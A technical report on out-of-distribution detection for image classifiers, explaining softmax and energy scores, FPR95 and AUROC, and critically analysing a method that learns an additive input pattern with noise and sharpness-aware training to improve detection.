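# Learned input patterns for out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers, and their robustness

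## Background: detecting unfamiliar images with a trained classifier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that its training did not cover. In image classification, the model is usually a neural network with a fixed list of classes, and OOD inputs are pictures of things not on that list. A network with ten classes of animals and vehicles must assign a photograph of a house number to one of those classes, and it may do so with a probability of 99%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, call such confident errors "silent failures". An OOD detector should catch them before anyone acts on the label, so that in a hospital, for example, the picture goes to a doctor instead.

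According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gave out-of-distribution detection its name and showed how to test detectors easily by training on one public image set and then feeding in images from another.

An image is in-distribution (ID) if its true class is on the classifier's list of classes, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is not. The distinction depends on the class and not on image quality, so a blurred picture of a dog is still ID for a classifier with a dog class, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. They also give a formal definition, having found none in earlier work. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for any fraction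 below 1, some region contains more than that fraction of its probability mass and arbitrarily little of the training distribution's. Pictures of cars labelled "car" meet this condition relative to a data set of animals.

Some OOD images are much harder to detect than others. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the forerunner of that benchmark, distinguishes near-OOD images, which resemble the training images in style and differ only in what they show, from far-OOD images, which also differ in style. For a network trained on small photographs of objects, photographs of other objects are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD.

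### Confidence without a matching class

A classifier with K classes turns an image into K numbers, one per class, which go by the name of logits. Write them z₁ to z_K. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

These probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows, so none is left for "none of these". An even spread across the classes could indicate doubt, but the exponential makes an even spread rare. If one class's logit is 5 higher than another's, that class gets about 148 times the probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute many overconfident predictions to this fast growth. When they fed pure Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

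*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent to produce images that no human could recognise but that networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence.

Classifiers can also be confident about ordinary pictures unlike those they were trained on. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small object photographs. Its largest class probability averaged 0.949 on CIFAR-10's test images, 0.800 on pictures of house numbers, and 0.825 on random noise.

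Hein and colleagues also proved that part of the problem comes from the architecture. A network made of rectified linear units (ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero) divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus an offset in each. If almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually stays inside one region, where every logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the largest logit and the others then grows without limit, so the probability of that class tends to one.

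Real images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but the construction still works rather well in practice. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence (the median factor was 8.1), then projected the pixels back into the permitted range. Confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the resulting images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding a specially built extra class removes the effect far from the training data, but this requires a different network.

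Misplaced confidence also has a more basic cause, which does not depend on extreme inputs. Training rewards a classifier only for features that separate its classes from each other. A classifier of cats and dogs may therefore label an airplane with confidence if the airplane happens to have some feature that tells cats from dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They also trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tried to detect dogs by measuring how far the network's internal features lay from those of the training classes. Detection was barely better than chance, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

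Li and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about an image's label differs from uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the training distribution. A classifier can assign a low class probability to an ambiguous ID image and a high one to a novel image. They see no simple fix for this problem. Their criticism applies to any detector that relies on a classifier trained only on ID images, including the main detector in this report, although they grant that simple probability-based detectors remain highly competitive on current benchmarks.

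### The softmax score and the energy score

Such detectors can work even though confidence is so unreliable, because they only need confidence to differ between familiar and unfamiliar images. The digit classifier that gave noise an average confidence of 91% gave real digits an even higher average, and Hendrycks and Gimpel could tell the two apart fairly well by comparing confidence scores.

A detector of this type computes a score s(x) from the classifier's outputs on an image x and compares it with a threshold τ. It accepts the image as ID if s(x) ≥ τ and flags it as OOD otherwise. The operator can set τ on ID images alone, for instance so that 95% of them pass. The simplest score is the one Hendrycks and Gimpel used, the largest class probability, known as the softmax score or maximum softmax probability (MSP):

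softmax score = maxₖ pₖ

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a replacement that skips the division:

energy score = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

(They define energy with the opposite sign, so that familiar images have low energy. The score here is their negative energy, and high values mean ID for both scores. They also allow for a temperature parameter, which they recommend leaving at 1.)

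Three classes are enough to see how the two behave.

| Logits | Softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 0, 0) | 0.9993 | 8.0007 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 2.24 |
| (7, 5, 5) | 0.787 | 7.24 |

For (8, 0, 0), the sum of exponentials is 2981.0 + 1 + 1 = 2983.0, so the softmax score is 2981.0/2983.0 = 0.9993 and the energy score is ln 2983.0 = 8.0007. For (2, 0, 0), the sum is 7.39 + 1 + 1 = 9.39, so the softmax score is 0.787 and the energy score is 2.24.

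The last row is (2, 0, 0) with 5 added to every logit. Its softmax score is unchanged, but its energy score is 5 higher. In general, adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c). This factor cancels in the softmax fraction, while the logarithm in the energy score turns it into an added c. So the softmax score depends only on the differences between the logits, and the energy score also depends on their overall level.

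Liu and colleagues argue that a detector should use the overall level of the logits. The logarithm of the softmax score equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be higher on ID images, so the subtraction removes part of the difference between ID and OOD images. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, which are too close for a threshold to separate reliably, but their energy scores are further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11.

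They further claim that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. This seems too strong, because the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, so two networks could have the same loss on every image and entirely different energy scores. Experiments are needed for each network to determine whether the level of its logits carries information about familiarity.

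### FPR95 and AUROC

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If one image in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts every image is right 99% of the time. Researchers mostly report two other measures.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. A lower FPR95 is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image. It ranges from 50% for a detector that guesses at random to 100% for a perfect one.

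Suppose that 100 ID images and 100 OOD images have these scores:

| Score | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID images | 60 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| OOD images | 0 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 50 |

A threshold of 6 accepts 95 ID images and the 20 OOD images at 7, so FPR95 is 20%. AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one ID and one OOD image in which the ID image scores higher. The 60 ID images at 9 score higher than all 100 OOD images (6,000 pairs), the 35 at 6 score higher than 80 of them (2,800 pairs), and the 5 at 2 score higher than 50 of them (250 pairs). The total is 9,050 out of 10,000 pairs, so AUROC is 90.5%.

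Now suppose the scores of five of the ID images drop from 6 to 2. To accept at least 95 ID images, the threshold must fall to 2, which also accepts 50 OOD images. FPR95 rises from 20% to 50%, while AUROC falls only from 90.5% to 89%. FPR95 is sensitive to the few lowest-scoring ID images, so a small change in the scores can change it a lot.

FPR95 can improve while AUROC gets worse. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Liu and colleagues, replacing the softmax score with the energy score lowered average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised average AUROC by only about one point. On pictures of textures, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8%, but AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. One metric alone is therefore not enough to call either score better.

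Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class, so their "FPR@95" is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. It isn't directly comparable with FPR@95 in papers that treat ID images as the positive class. In the first version of the example above, it would be 40%, not 20%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

### The image sets

The smaller experiments in this field rely almost entirely on nine public image sets, using some as training data, some as OOD test data, and a few as both.

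- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, spread over 100 classes.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.
- SVHN consists of digits from photographs of house numbers.
- Textures contains 5,640 images of surface patterns.
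- Places365 is a collection of photographs of scenes, indoors and outdoors.
- LSUN is another large collection with many scene photographs, which OOD experiments often use in cropped or shrunken form.
- iSUN contains scene photographs from a project that tracked viewers' eye movements by webcam.
- tiny-ImageNet is a cut-down ImageNet with 200 classes and smaller pictures.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and tiny-ImageNet as near-OOD and SVHN, Textures and Places365 as far-OOD. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) uses the same grouping, but it is a convention and others are possible. Because ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much, Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD sets by how hard they had proved for existing detectors rather than by content. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead measured distances between image sets with CLIP, a model that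 relates pictures to text, and sorted the sets into near, mid and far. They classed SVHN as mid for the CIFAR sets and far for tiny-ImageNet.

Some images in the out-of-distribution set may belong to classes the classifier was trained on. Yang and colleagues removed 1,207 images from tiny-ImageNet because they belonged to CIFAR-10 classes, and another 1,305 from Places365. If such an image stays in the test, a detector that correctly accepts it is scored as wrong.

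### Changing the input and keeping the weights

Retraining the classifier can greatly improve detection, at least of far-OOD images. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give uniform class probabilities on noise images and on the nearby variants that made it most confident. FPR95 fell from 78.3% to 11.8% on SVHN, but only from 71.5% to 71.1% on CIFAR-100. Retraining a large network also takes a lot of compute, and it replaces a classifier that may already be deployed and working acceptably on its ordinary task.

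Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking for Out-of-distribution Detection*, leave the classifier's weights unchanged and change the input. They learn a single array of numbers w, the same size as an image, and add it to every image before classification, so the detector uses s(x + w) instead of s(x). They choose w so that ID images with w added score high and w alone scores low, using no OOD images. They hope that an unfamiliar image, which lacks the content that goes with high scores, will score about as low as w alone. This is a form of model reprogramming, which means getting a frozen model to do a new job by altering its input.

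Wang and colleagues call their learned pattern a watermark, though it is not meant to prove who owns an image or a model, as watermarks are in most of the machine-learning literature. The two kinds are easy to confuse in a search because some ownership watermarks also involve OOD images. *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) cuts patches from one secret picture, stamps a trigger on some of them, and fine-tunes a network until it assigns the stamped patches to a class chosen in advance. An owner who finds the same behaviour in a suspected copy has evidence of theft. This method changes the network's weights and leaves ordinary inputs alone, whereas Wang and colleagues change the inputs and not the weights.

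## How the input pattern is learned

Wang and colleagues find the pattern w by gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network's weights. The loss to minimise is

L(w) = Σᵢ ℓ_ID(xᵢ + w, yᵢ) + β Σⱼ ℓ_OOD(εⱼ + w)

Each xᵢ is a training image and yᵢ is its label. Each εⱼ is an array of Gaussian noise, the same size as an image, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ₁. The ID loss ℓ_ID is small when the classifier gives an image plus the pattern a high score, and the noise loss ℓ_OOD is small when it gives noise plus the pattern a low score. The weight β ≥ 0 sets how much the noise loss counts.

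The noise is added because the pattern without it is only a single input. If training lowered the score only at that point, a tiny change to the input might raise it again. Wang and colleagues warn that such a pattern "hardly generalizes to real-world OOD cases".

### The training loop

Training proceeds as follows.

1. Fill w with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.001, so that the pattern starts out close to zero.
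2. Draw a batch of m labelled training images and m fresh noise arrays.
3. Add w to all of them, run the 2m results through the classifier and compute L(w).
4. Compute the gradient of L with respect to w. Move a distance ρ along it, in the direction that increases the loss, and compute the gradient again at this trial point w + κ.
5. Go back to w and update it by the rule w ← w − α sign(∇L(w + κ)).
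6. Repeat from step 2 with a new batch.

Step 4 uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimiser that lowers the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the current solution. With ρ = 0, SAM has no effect and the update uses the gradient at w itself.

On the two CIFAR datasets, Wang and colleagues run this loop for 50 passes through the training images, with a step size α of 0.01 that falls to 0.001 after 25 passes. On ImageNet they make ten passes and lower α after five. At test time, applying the pattern requires one addition per pixel and no further gradient computation.

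Step 5 uses only the sign of the gradient, so every entry in the pattern moves the same distance however strongly it affects the loss. Suppose the gradient at three pixels is 300, 0.2 and −0.001. With α = 0.01, plain gradient descent would change them by −3, −0.002 and +0.00001, whereas the sign rule changes them by −0.01, −0.01 and +0.01. Wang and colleagues chose the rule because optimisation over inputs easily gets stuck at poor solutions.

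The pseudocode subtracts α times the raw gradient, although the accompanying text mentions taking the gradient's sign. The published results seem more likely to come from the sign version, because α is 0.01 for both versions of the loss, even though their gradients can differ in size by a factor of hundreds. For a replication, the official code, which is public on GitHub, is a better source for the update rule than the pseudocode.

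### The losses for the softmax score

For the softmax score, Wang and colleagues borrow a pair of losses from outlier exposure, a method that retrains a classifier on real OOD pictures. With class probabilities p₁ to p_K, the losses are

ℓ_ID = −log p_y

ℓ_OOD = −(1/K)(log p₁ + … + log p_K)

The ID loss is the ordinary cross-entropy to the true label, so it is low only when the classifier is confident in the right class. For example, logits of (8, 0, −1) for three classes give a softmax score of 0.9995. The score is the same whichever class is correct, but the loss is 0.0005 if the true class is the first and 9.0005 if it is the third.

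The noise loss is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. Both the loss and the softmax score are lowest when all K classes are equally probable, where the loss equals log K. For three classes, this minimum is 1.10, while the logits (8, 0, −1) give a loss of 5.67.

Both losses fit the score well. The ID loss usually starts low, because a network trained for 200 passes already assigns most of its training images to the right class with high confidence. Its main purpose is probably to keep the noise term from producing a pattern that flattens the class probabilities on every input, which would lower the scores of ID images along with those of noise.

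### The losses for the energy score

Liu and colleagues also had losses for retraining a network with the energy score. Wang and colleagues considered the logarithm of a sum of exponentials hard to optimise, so they dropped the logarithm and wrote

ℓ_ID = exp(−z₁/T₁) + … + exp(−z_K/T₁)

ℓ_OOD = exp(z₁/T₂) + … + exp(z_K/T₂)

where z₁ to z_K are the logits and T₁ and T₂ are positive constants. For CIFAR-10 they use T₁ = 0.2 and T₂ = 0.7.

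The noise loss is closely related to the energy score. With T₂ = 1, its logarithm would be exactly the energy score, so lowering one lowers the other. The ID loss is another matter. With logits (8, 0, −1) and T₁ = 0.2, its three terms are

exp(−40) + exp(0) + exp(5) = 0.000… + 1 + 148.4 = 149.4

The lowest logit supplies 99.3% of the total and the highest supplies practically nothing. The label does not appear in the formula at all, so a correctly classified image and a misclassified one with the same logits have the same loss. Small changes to the logits show how far this loss can depart from the score it is meant to raise:

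| Logits | ID loss, T₁ = 0.2 | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 0, −1) | 149.4 | 8.0005 |
| (9, 0, −1) | 149.4 | 9.0002 |
| (8, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 8.0007 |
| (9, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 9.0005 |

Raising the top logit by 1 raises the energy score by almost exactly 1 but does not change the loss. Nearly all of the loss disappears when the bottom logit rises by 1, though the energy score barely changes. Both numbers improve much only in the last row, where all three logits rise together. The ID loss therefore helps the detector to the extent that a pattern that raises the lowest logit also raises the highest.

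The same exponential also weights images unevenly. An image whose lowest logit is −2 contributes exp(10), about 22,000, as much as 148 images whose lowest logit is −1. A few images with very negative logits can therefore dominate a batch. FPR95 depends on the images with low energy scores, which may not be the same ones.

On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues use T₁ = 0.9, and the imbalance is milder (the lowest of the three example logits would supply 75% of the loss). But T₂ is 0.1, so a logit of 9 on a noise input contributes exp(90), about 10³⁹, which is too large for single-precision arithmetic. Dropping the logarithm, which was meant to make the computation easier, makes this overflow harder to avoid, because standard routines for the logarithm of a sum of exponentials prevent it by subtracting the largest logit first.

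The energy version still produced a better CIFAR-10 detector than the softmax version. Its pattern also reduced the classifier's accuracy less than the softmax pattern did, even though only the softmax loss uses labels.

### What happens without the noise term

Setting β to zero removes the noise term and leaves only the ID loss. Wang and colleagues included this case in a sweep over β. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over iSUN, Places365, Textures, SVHN and LSUN.

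| Training set and score | No pattern | β = 0 | Best β tried | Largest β tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 55.70 | 49.91 | 38.65 (β = 3.5) | 40.11 (β = 5) |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 37.67 | 33.31 | 23.68 (β = 0.1) | 50.71 (β = 1) |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 82.97 | 83.25 | 76.43 (β = 2.5) | 78.55 (β = 5) |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 81.61 | 93.23 | 74.78 (β = 1.2) | 82.20 (β = 2) |

On CIFAR-10, the ID term alone gives about a third of the best improvement with either score. On CIFAR-100, it brings no improvement with the softmax score and makes the energy score worse than with no pattern.

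The 93.23 may be a misprint for 83.23, because the AUROC in the same row is 73.73%, and elsewhere in these CIFAR-100 experiments a similar AUROC comes with an FPR95 of about 83%. The same sweep contains an AUROC of 90.11% between neighbours near 80%, which looks like another error. If the correct figure is 83.23, the pattern is still worse than none, but by less than two points rather than almost twelve.

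The energy loss may explain why this can happen. Without the noise term, L(w) falls whenever the pattern raises the lowest logits on ID images, even if it also raises the logits on every other input. If logits rise as much on OOD images as on ID images, detection does not improve, and if they rise more on OOD images, it gets worse. The noise term penalizes patterns that raise logits on inputs in general.

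The ID term's effect on the CIFAR-10 softmax detector is a bit surprising, because a well-trained network has very little softmax loss on its own training images. With raw gradients, the pattern might hardly have moved from its starting values. The sign rule moves every entry by the full α even when the gradient is tiny, which may be why FPR95 changed by almost six points. This is further, though indirect, evidence that the experiments used the gradient's sign.

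The best β on CIFAR-10 also depends on the score, at 3.5 for softmax and 0.1 for energy. The two versions measure loss on different scales, so the same β has a different effect in each. The energy score is very sensitive to β, and at β = 0.6 the pattern already gives worse results than no pattern (42.57%).

Small differences in this comparison are probably noise, because results for neighbouring values of β sometimes differ by several points in no clear order. On CIFAR-10 with the softmax score, for example, FPR95 is 40.47 at β = 1, 43.89 at 1.5 and 38.95 at 2. Wang and colleagues removed the noise term but never the ID term, so the sweep does not show how well the noise term would do alone.

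### From noise to unseen images

The loss uses no OOD images, but Wang and colleagues still expect them to score low. They reason that an OOD image has no ID content, so the classifier should respond to the image with the pattern added much as it responds to the pattern alone.

It is doubtful that an OOD image can be treated as an absence of ID content. It may share features with the trained classes, like the airplane that a classifier of cats and dogs labels with confidence. Any ordinary photograph also has outlines and large areas of a single colour, which noise lacks, so an OOD photograph may be closer to the ID images used in the loss than to the noise.

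Some evidence supports the idea that classifiers detect novel images by the absence of familiar features. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the familiarity hypothesis and credits it to Dietterich and Guyer. In its experiments with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, unknown images were easier to detect after cropping than after resizing. The paper's explanation is that cropping breaks up an image's overall structure, while resizing leaves more features that also occur in CIFAR-10. If so, the argument of Wang and colleagues should get weaker as OOD images share more features with the familiar data.

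Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that relying on missing features wastes information. During training, a classifier learns small weights for features that don't help separate its classes, and these weights suppress the features before they can affect the logits. Some of these features would have helped separate known from unknown classes. Their detector uses features from both before and after this suppression, and their ablations show that it needs both. The softmax and energy scores use only the logits, so a learned pattern can't restore the suppressed information directly. It can only change the input, which may change the logits.

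Li and colleagues offer more direct evidence that OOD images can share enough features with in-distribution images to get confident answers. On the "striped" class of the Textures set, logit-based detectors for ImageNet classifiers did about as well as chance. Across 14 ImageNet models and several OOD sets, their FPR95 averaged above 60%. Detection is also harder when ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, which makes the classifier less certain. When Li and colleagues compared only these pictures with a difficult OOD set, AUROC was only about 60%.

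In another experiment, they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for anything else, which they filled with pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble its training examples, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to keyboards and porcupines. What the network learned from one kind of OOD example carried over only to similar ones. Noise resembles hardly any real photograph, so this result suggests that using noise to represent all unfamiliar inputs would not work well.

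That is too pessimistic, though, because the noise term clearly helps on real photographs in the sweep over β. A pattern also has far fewer adjustable numbers than a network, so it is less able to learn a rule that fits only noise. Li and colleagues did not test a learned pattern, so their experiments show a weakness in the argument rather than a failure of the method.

Wang and colleagues ran one test where shared features should matter, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. The pattern lowered the energy score's FPR95 by 2.5 points, from 52.25% to 49.75%, compared with an average of about 14 points on their five other OOD sets. Hein and colleagues had similarly found that retraining on noise helped more on SVHN than on CIFAR-100. Both results fit the view that low scores on noise carry over to images that share few features with the training classes, and much less to images that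 share many.

Poor results on near-OOD images can also come from a faulty test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one widely used near-OOD benchmark counted a trained class as unfamiliar, which penalized detectors for correctly accepting images from that class, and that correcting the protocol raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper still presents its findings as support for those of Li and colleagues, because it measures a similar gap between detectors that were exposed to OOD data and those that were not.

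### Why the classifier must be nonlinear

A fixed pattern can do very little to a linear classifier. Such a classifier computes its logits as f(x) = Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b is a list of biases, one per class. Adding the pattern gives

f(x + w) = Ax + b + Aw

The extra term Aw does not depend on x, so it shifts the logits of every image, ID or OOD, by the same K numbers. This is equivalent to changing the biases from b to b + Aw.

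For example, let images have two pixels, let the first logit be twice the first pixel and let the second logit be the second pixel. The pattern (1, −3) then shifts the logits by (2, −3):

| Image | Logits without pattern | Logits with pattern | Energy score without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (6, 1) | (8, −2) | 6.01 / 8.00 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, −1) | 2.13 / 2.05 |

The difference between the two energy scores grows from 3.9 to 6.0, so even a constant shift can help a detector if ID and OOD images tend to favour different classes. But adding 2 and −3 to the biases would have the same effect, and for CIFAR-10 this requires only ten numbers instead of a whole image. A shift that is equal for all classes does not change how either score ranks the images, so AUROC and FPR95 do not change.

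Any effect of the pattern beyond a change of bias has to come from the nonlinear parts of the network. Suppose the input to a rectified linear unit is 0.5 for an ID image and −2 for an OOD image, and the pattern adds 1 to both. The unit's output rises from 0.5 to 1.5 for the ID image but stays at zero for the OOD image, whose input is still negative. If later layers turn this unit's output into a higher logit, the gap between the two images' scores widens.

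A deep network has many thousands of such units, and a pattern can switch some of them on or off for particular images. Each of the linear regions that Hein and colleagues described has its own matrix A, so the shift Aw differs between images in different regions even if the pattern moves neither image across a boundary.

It is unclear how much of the measured gain requires this, because Wang and colleagues do not compare the pattern with a learned change to the K biases. That comparison would take little compute and would be especially informative for the energy version, whose ID loss falls whenever the logits rise together.

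### The size and appearance of the pattern

The pattern, w, has few entries. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so w has 3,072 entries, compared with about 2.2 million weights in WRN-40-2, the network Wang and colleagues use for most of their experiments. For ImageNet pictures at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, w would have 150,528 entries. Wang and colleagues consider this small size an advantage when OOD data are lacking, and note that an operator can train the pattern after the classifier is in service.

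The pattern need not be faint, because the method has no stated limit on how large an entry may grow. The radius ρ in the optimiser restricts only the trial step κ. At α = 0.01, the sign rule moves an entry by 0.01 per update. Pixel values usually span about four units after normalisation, so an entry whose gradient kept the same sign could cross that span in about 400 updates. One pass through CIFAR's 50,000 training images in batches of 64 takes 782 updates.

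A masking experiment shows that some entries grow very large. Wang and colleagues zeroed all entries above or below a certain magnitude in the CIFAR-10 energy pattern.

| Entries kept | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 23.69 |
| Magnitude above 0.1 | 30.46 |
| Magnitude above 1 | 37.72 |
| Magnitude above 10 | 37.66 |
| Magnitude below 10 | 36.72 |
| Magnitude below 1 | 51.28 |
| Magnitude below 0.1 | 42.06 |
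| None (no pattern) | 37.67 |

Removing the entries above 10 lowers performance by 13 points. The paper gives no units, but the values are presumably normalised, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1 would be negligible on the 0-to-255 scale of stored images. If so, an entry of 10 is more than twice the range of values in a natural image.

The weak entries matter too. Dropping those below 0.1 raises FPR95 by almost seven points, and keeping only those below 1 is much worse than using no pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that the pattern works as a whole, which the results support. They also write that masking even a small portion makes detection worse than using no pattern, but this is too strong. FPR95 is 37.67% without a pattern, and it is still slightly better than that when only the entries below 0.1 are removed, and clearly better when only those above 10 are removed.

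In the published pictures, the pattern visibly overwrites the edges of an image but leaves the centre recognisable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the centre preserves the content the detector needs, while the edges may hold knowledge that the network had but did not use. A simpler explanation is that CIFAR photographs mostly show their object in the middle, so the pattern can overwrite the border without raising the ID loss much. Both explanations fit the pictures. Over five training runs from different random starts, the areas where the pattern was strongest had similar shapes as long as the data set and the score were the same, so the initial noise does not determine their placement.

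Wang and colleagues clip the pictures to the normal brightness range for display. The method as defined does not clip, so the classifier receives the plain sum x + w. Near the edges, this sum may contain values that no photograph could contain and that were absent from the classifier's training data.

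## What noise during training does

The Gaussian noise in the training loss keeps the score low for inputs near the bare pattern as well as for the pattern itself. It also substitutes for the OOD images that the training lacks. Fairly weak noise could achieve the first effect, but noise that substitutes for photographs has to cover a much wider range of inputs.

Training on CIFAR uses 2.5 million different noise arrays, so the pattern can't adapt to any particular one. It has to lower the average loss over all of them.

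### Smoothing the loss around the pattern

Write g(w) for the noise loss on the bare pattern. For a small noise array ε, a Taylor expansion gives

g(w + ε) ≈ g(w) + ε·∇g(w) + ½ εᵀHε

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of g. The noise has mean zero, so the middle term averages to zero. The entries of ε are independent, so products of two different entries also average to zero, while the square of each entry averages σ₁². Only the diagonal of H survives:

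E[g(w + ε)] ≈ g(w) + (σ₁²/2) tr(H)

The trace tr(H) is the sum of H's diagonal entries and measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around w. Training with weak noise therefore amounts to minimising the original loss plus a penalty on curvature.

Suppose that, without noise, one pattern has a loss of 1.0 and another has a loss of 1.2, so the first is better. Their traces are 50 and 5. With σ₁ = 0.4, the factor σ₁²/2 is 0.08, so the expected losses are 1.0 + 4.0 = 5.0 and 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, and the second pattern is much better.

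For the energy version, an exact formula shows what the penalty does. Inside one of the network's linear regions, noise changes the logit zₖ by aₖ·ε, where aₖ is the gradient of that logit with respect to the input. Averaging over the noise gives

E[exp((zₖ + aₖ·ε)/T₂)] = exp(zₖ/T₂) · exp(σ₁²‖aₖ‖²/(2T₂²))

The second factor depends only on how steeply the logit changes with the input. With the CIFAR-10 settings σ₁ = 0.6 and T₂ = 0.7, the factor is 1.44 for a gradient of length 1 and 27.3 for a gradient of length 3. Noise therefore favours patterns around which the logits are both low and fairly insensitive to the input.

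In the same example, the second-order approximation would give 4.3 instead of 27.3 for the steeper logit. The noise in these experiments is large. A CIFAR array has 3,072 entries, so noise with σ₁ = 0.4 has a length of about 0.4 × √3072 = 22, and nearly every noise array is within one unit of that length. A photograph whose normalised pixels have a standard deviation of 1 has a length of about 55. Noise this large can carry the input across many linear regions, and training hardly ever evaluates the noise loss close to w. The curvature penalty explains why noise smooths the loss, but it can't predict the loss accurately at this noise level.

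### Smoothing with the worst change

SAM, the optimiser that the training loop uses, smooths the loss in a different way. Instead of averaging over random changes to the pattern, it minimises the loss at the worst change of length at most ρ:

L_SAM(w) = max L(w + κ) over all κ with ‖κ‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the true maximum would take too much computation, so SAM treats the loss as linear within the radius. The worst change then points along the gradient:

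κ = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

This change raises the loss by about ρ‖∇L(w)‖, so SAM penalises the steepness of the loss, whereas noise penalises its curvature. SAM also acts on the whole loss, including the term for ID images. Wang and colleagues add noise only to the bare pattern, so the noise does not directly stabilise the scores of ID images.

Because the classifier receives the sum of image and pattern, changing the pattern by κ has the same effect as shifting every image by κ:

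x + (w + κ) = (x + κ) + w

SAM therefore prepares the detector for a single shift common to all inputs, but not for an attacker who computes a separate change for each image.

For the CIFAR-10 softmax detector, the noise has a length of 22 and the SAM radius is 1. The noise spreads over 3,072 directions, so its typical size along any one direction, including the gradient's, is only 0.4. SAM puts its entire length into the gradient's direction, so the noise is not 22 times as disruptive as SAM.

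### Detection with and without noise

Wang and colleagues trained patterns at eleven noise levels from 0 to 2 and kept all other settings, including the SAM radius, at their best values. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the same five OOD sets as the sweep over β. The last column is the mean of the ten non-zero levels, because comparing training without noise to this mean is fairer than comparing it to the best of the ten.

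| Training set and score | σ₁ = 0 | Best non-zero level | σ₁ = 2.0 | Mean of non-zero levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 48.71 | 38.66 (σ₁ = 0.4) | 42.11 | 41.8 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 27.97 | 24.50 (σ₁ = 0.6) | 28.49 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 83.07 | 76.57 (σ₁ = 1.0) | 82.37 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 75.01 | 75.57 (σ₁ = 1.0) | 77.26 | 76.6 |

Noise clearly helps the softmax detectors. On both training sets, all ten non-zero noise levels gave a lower FPR95 than zero noise. On CIFAR-10, the ten results lie between 38.66% and 43.88%, well below the 48.71% without noise. On CIFAR-100, the improvement at σ₁ = 2.0 is less than one percentage point, but FPR95 falls fairly steadily as noise increases towards the middle of the range and then rises again, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance.

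The size of the CIFAR-10 gain is less certain. Wang and colleagues report a gain of ten points, but the same settings gave an FPR95 of 42.86% in their main results. Measured from that figure, the gain is about six points.

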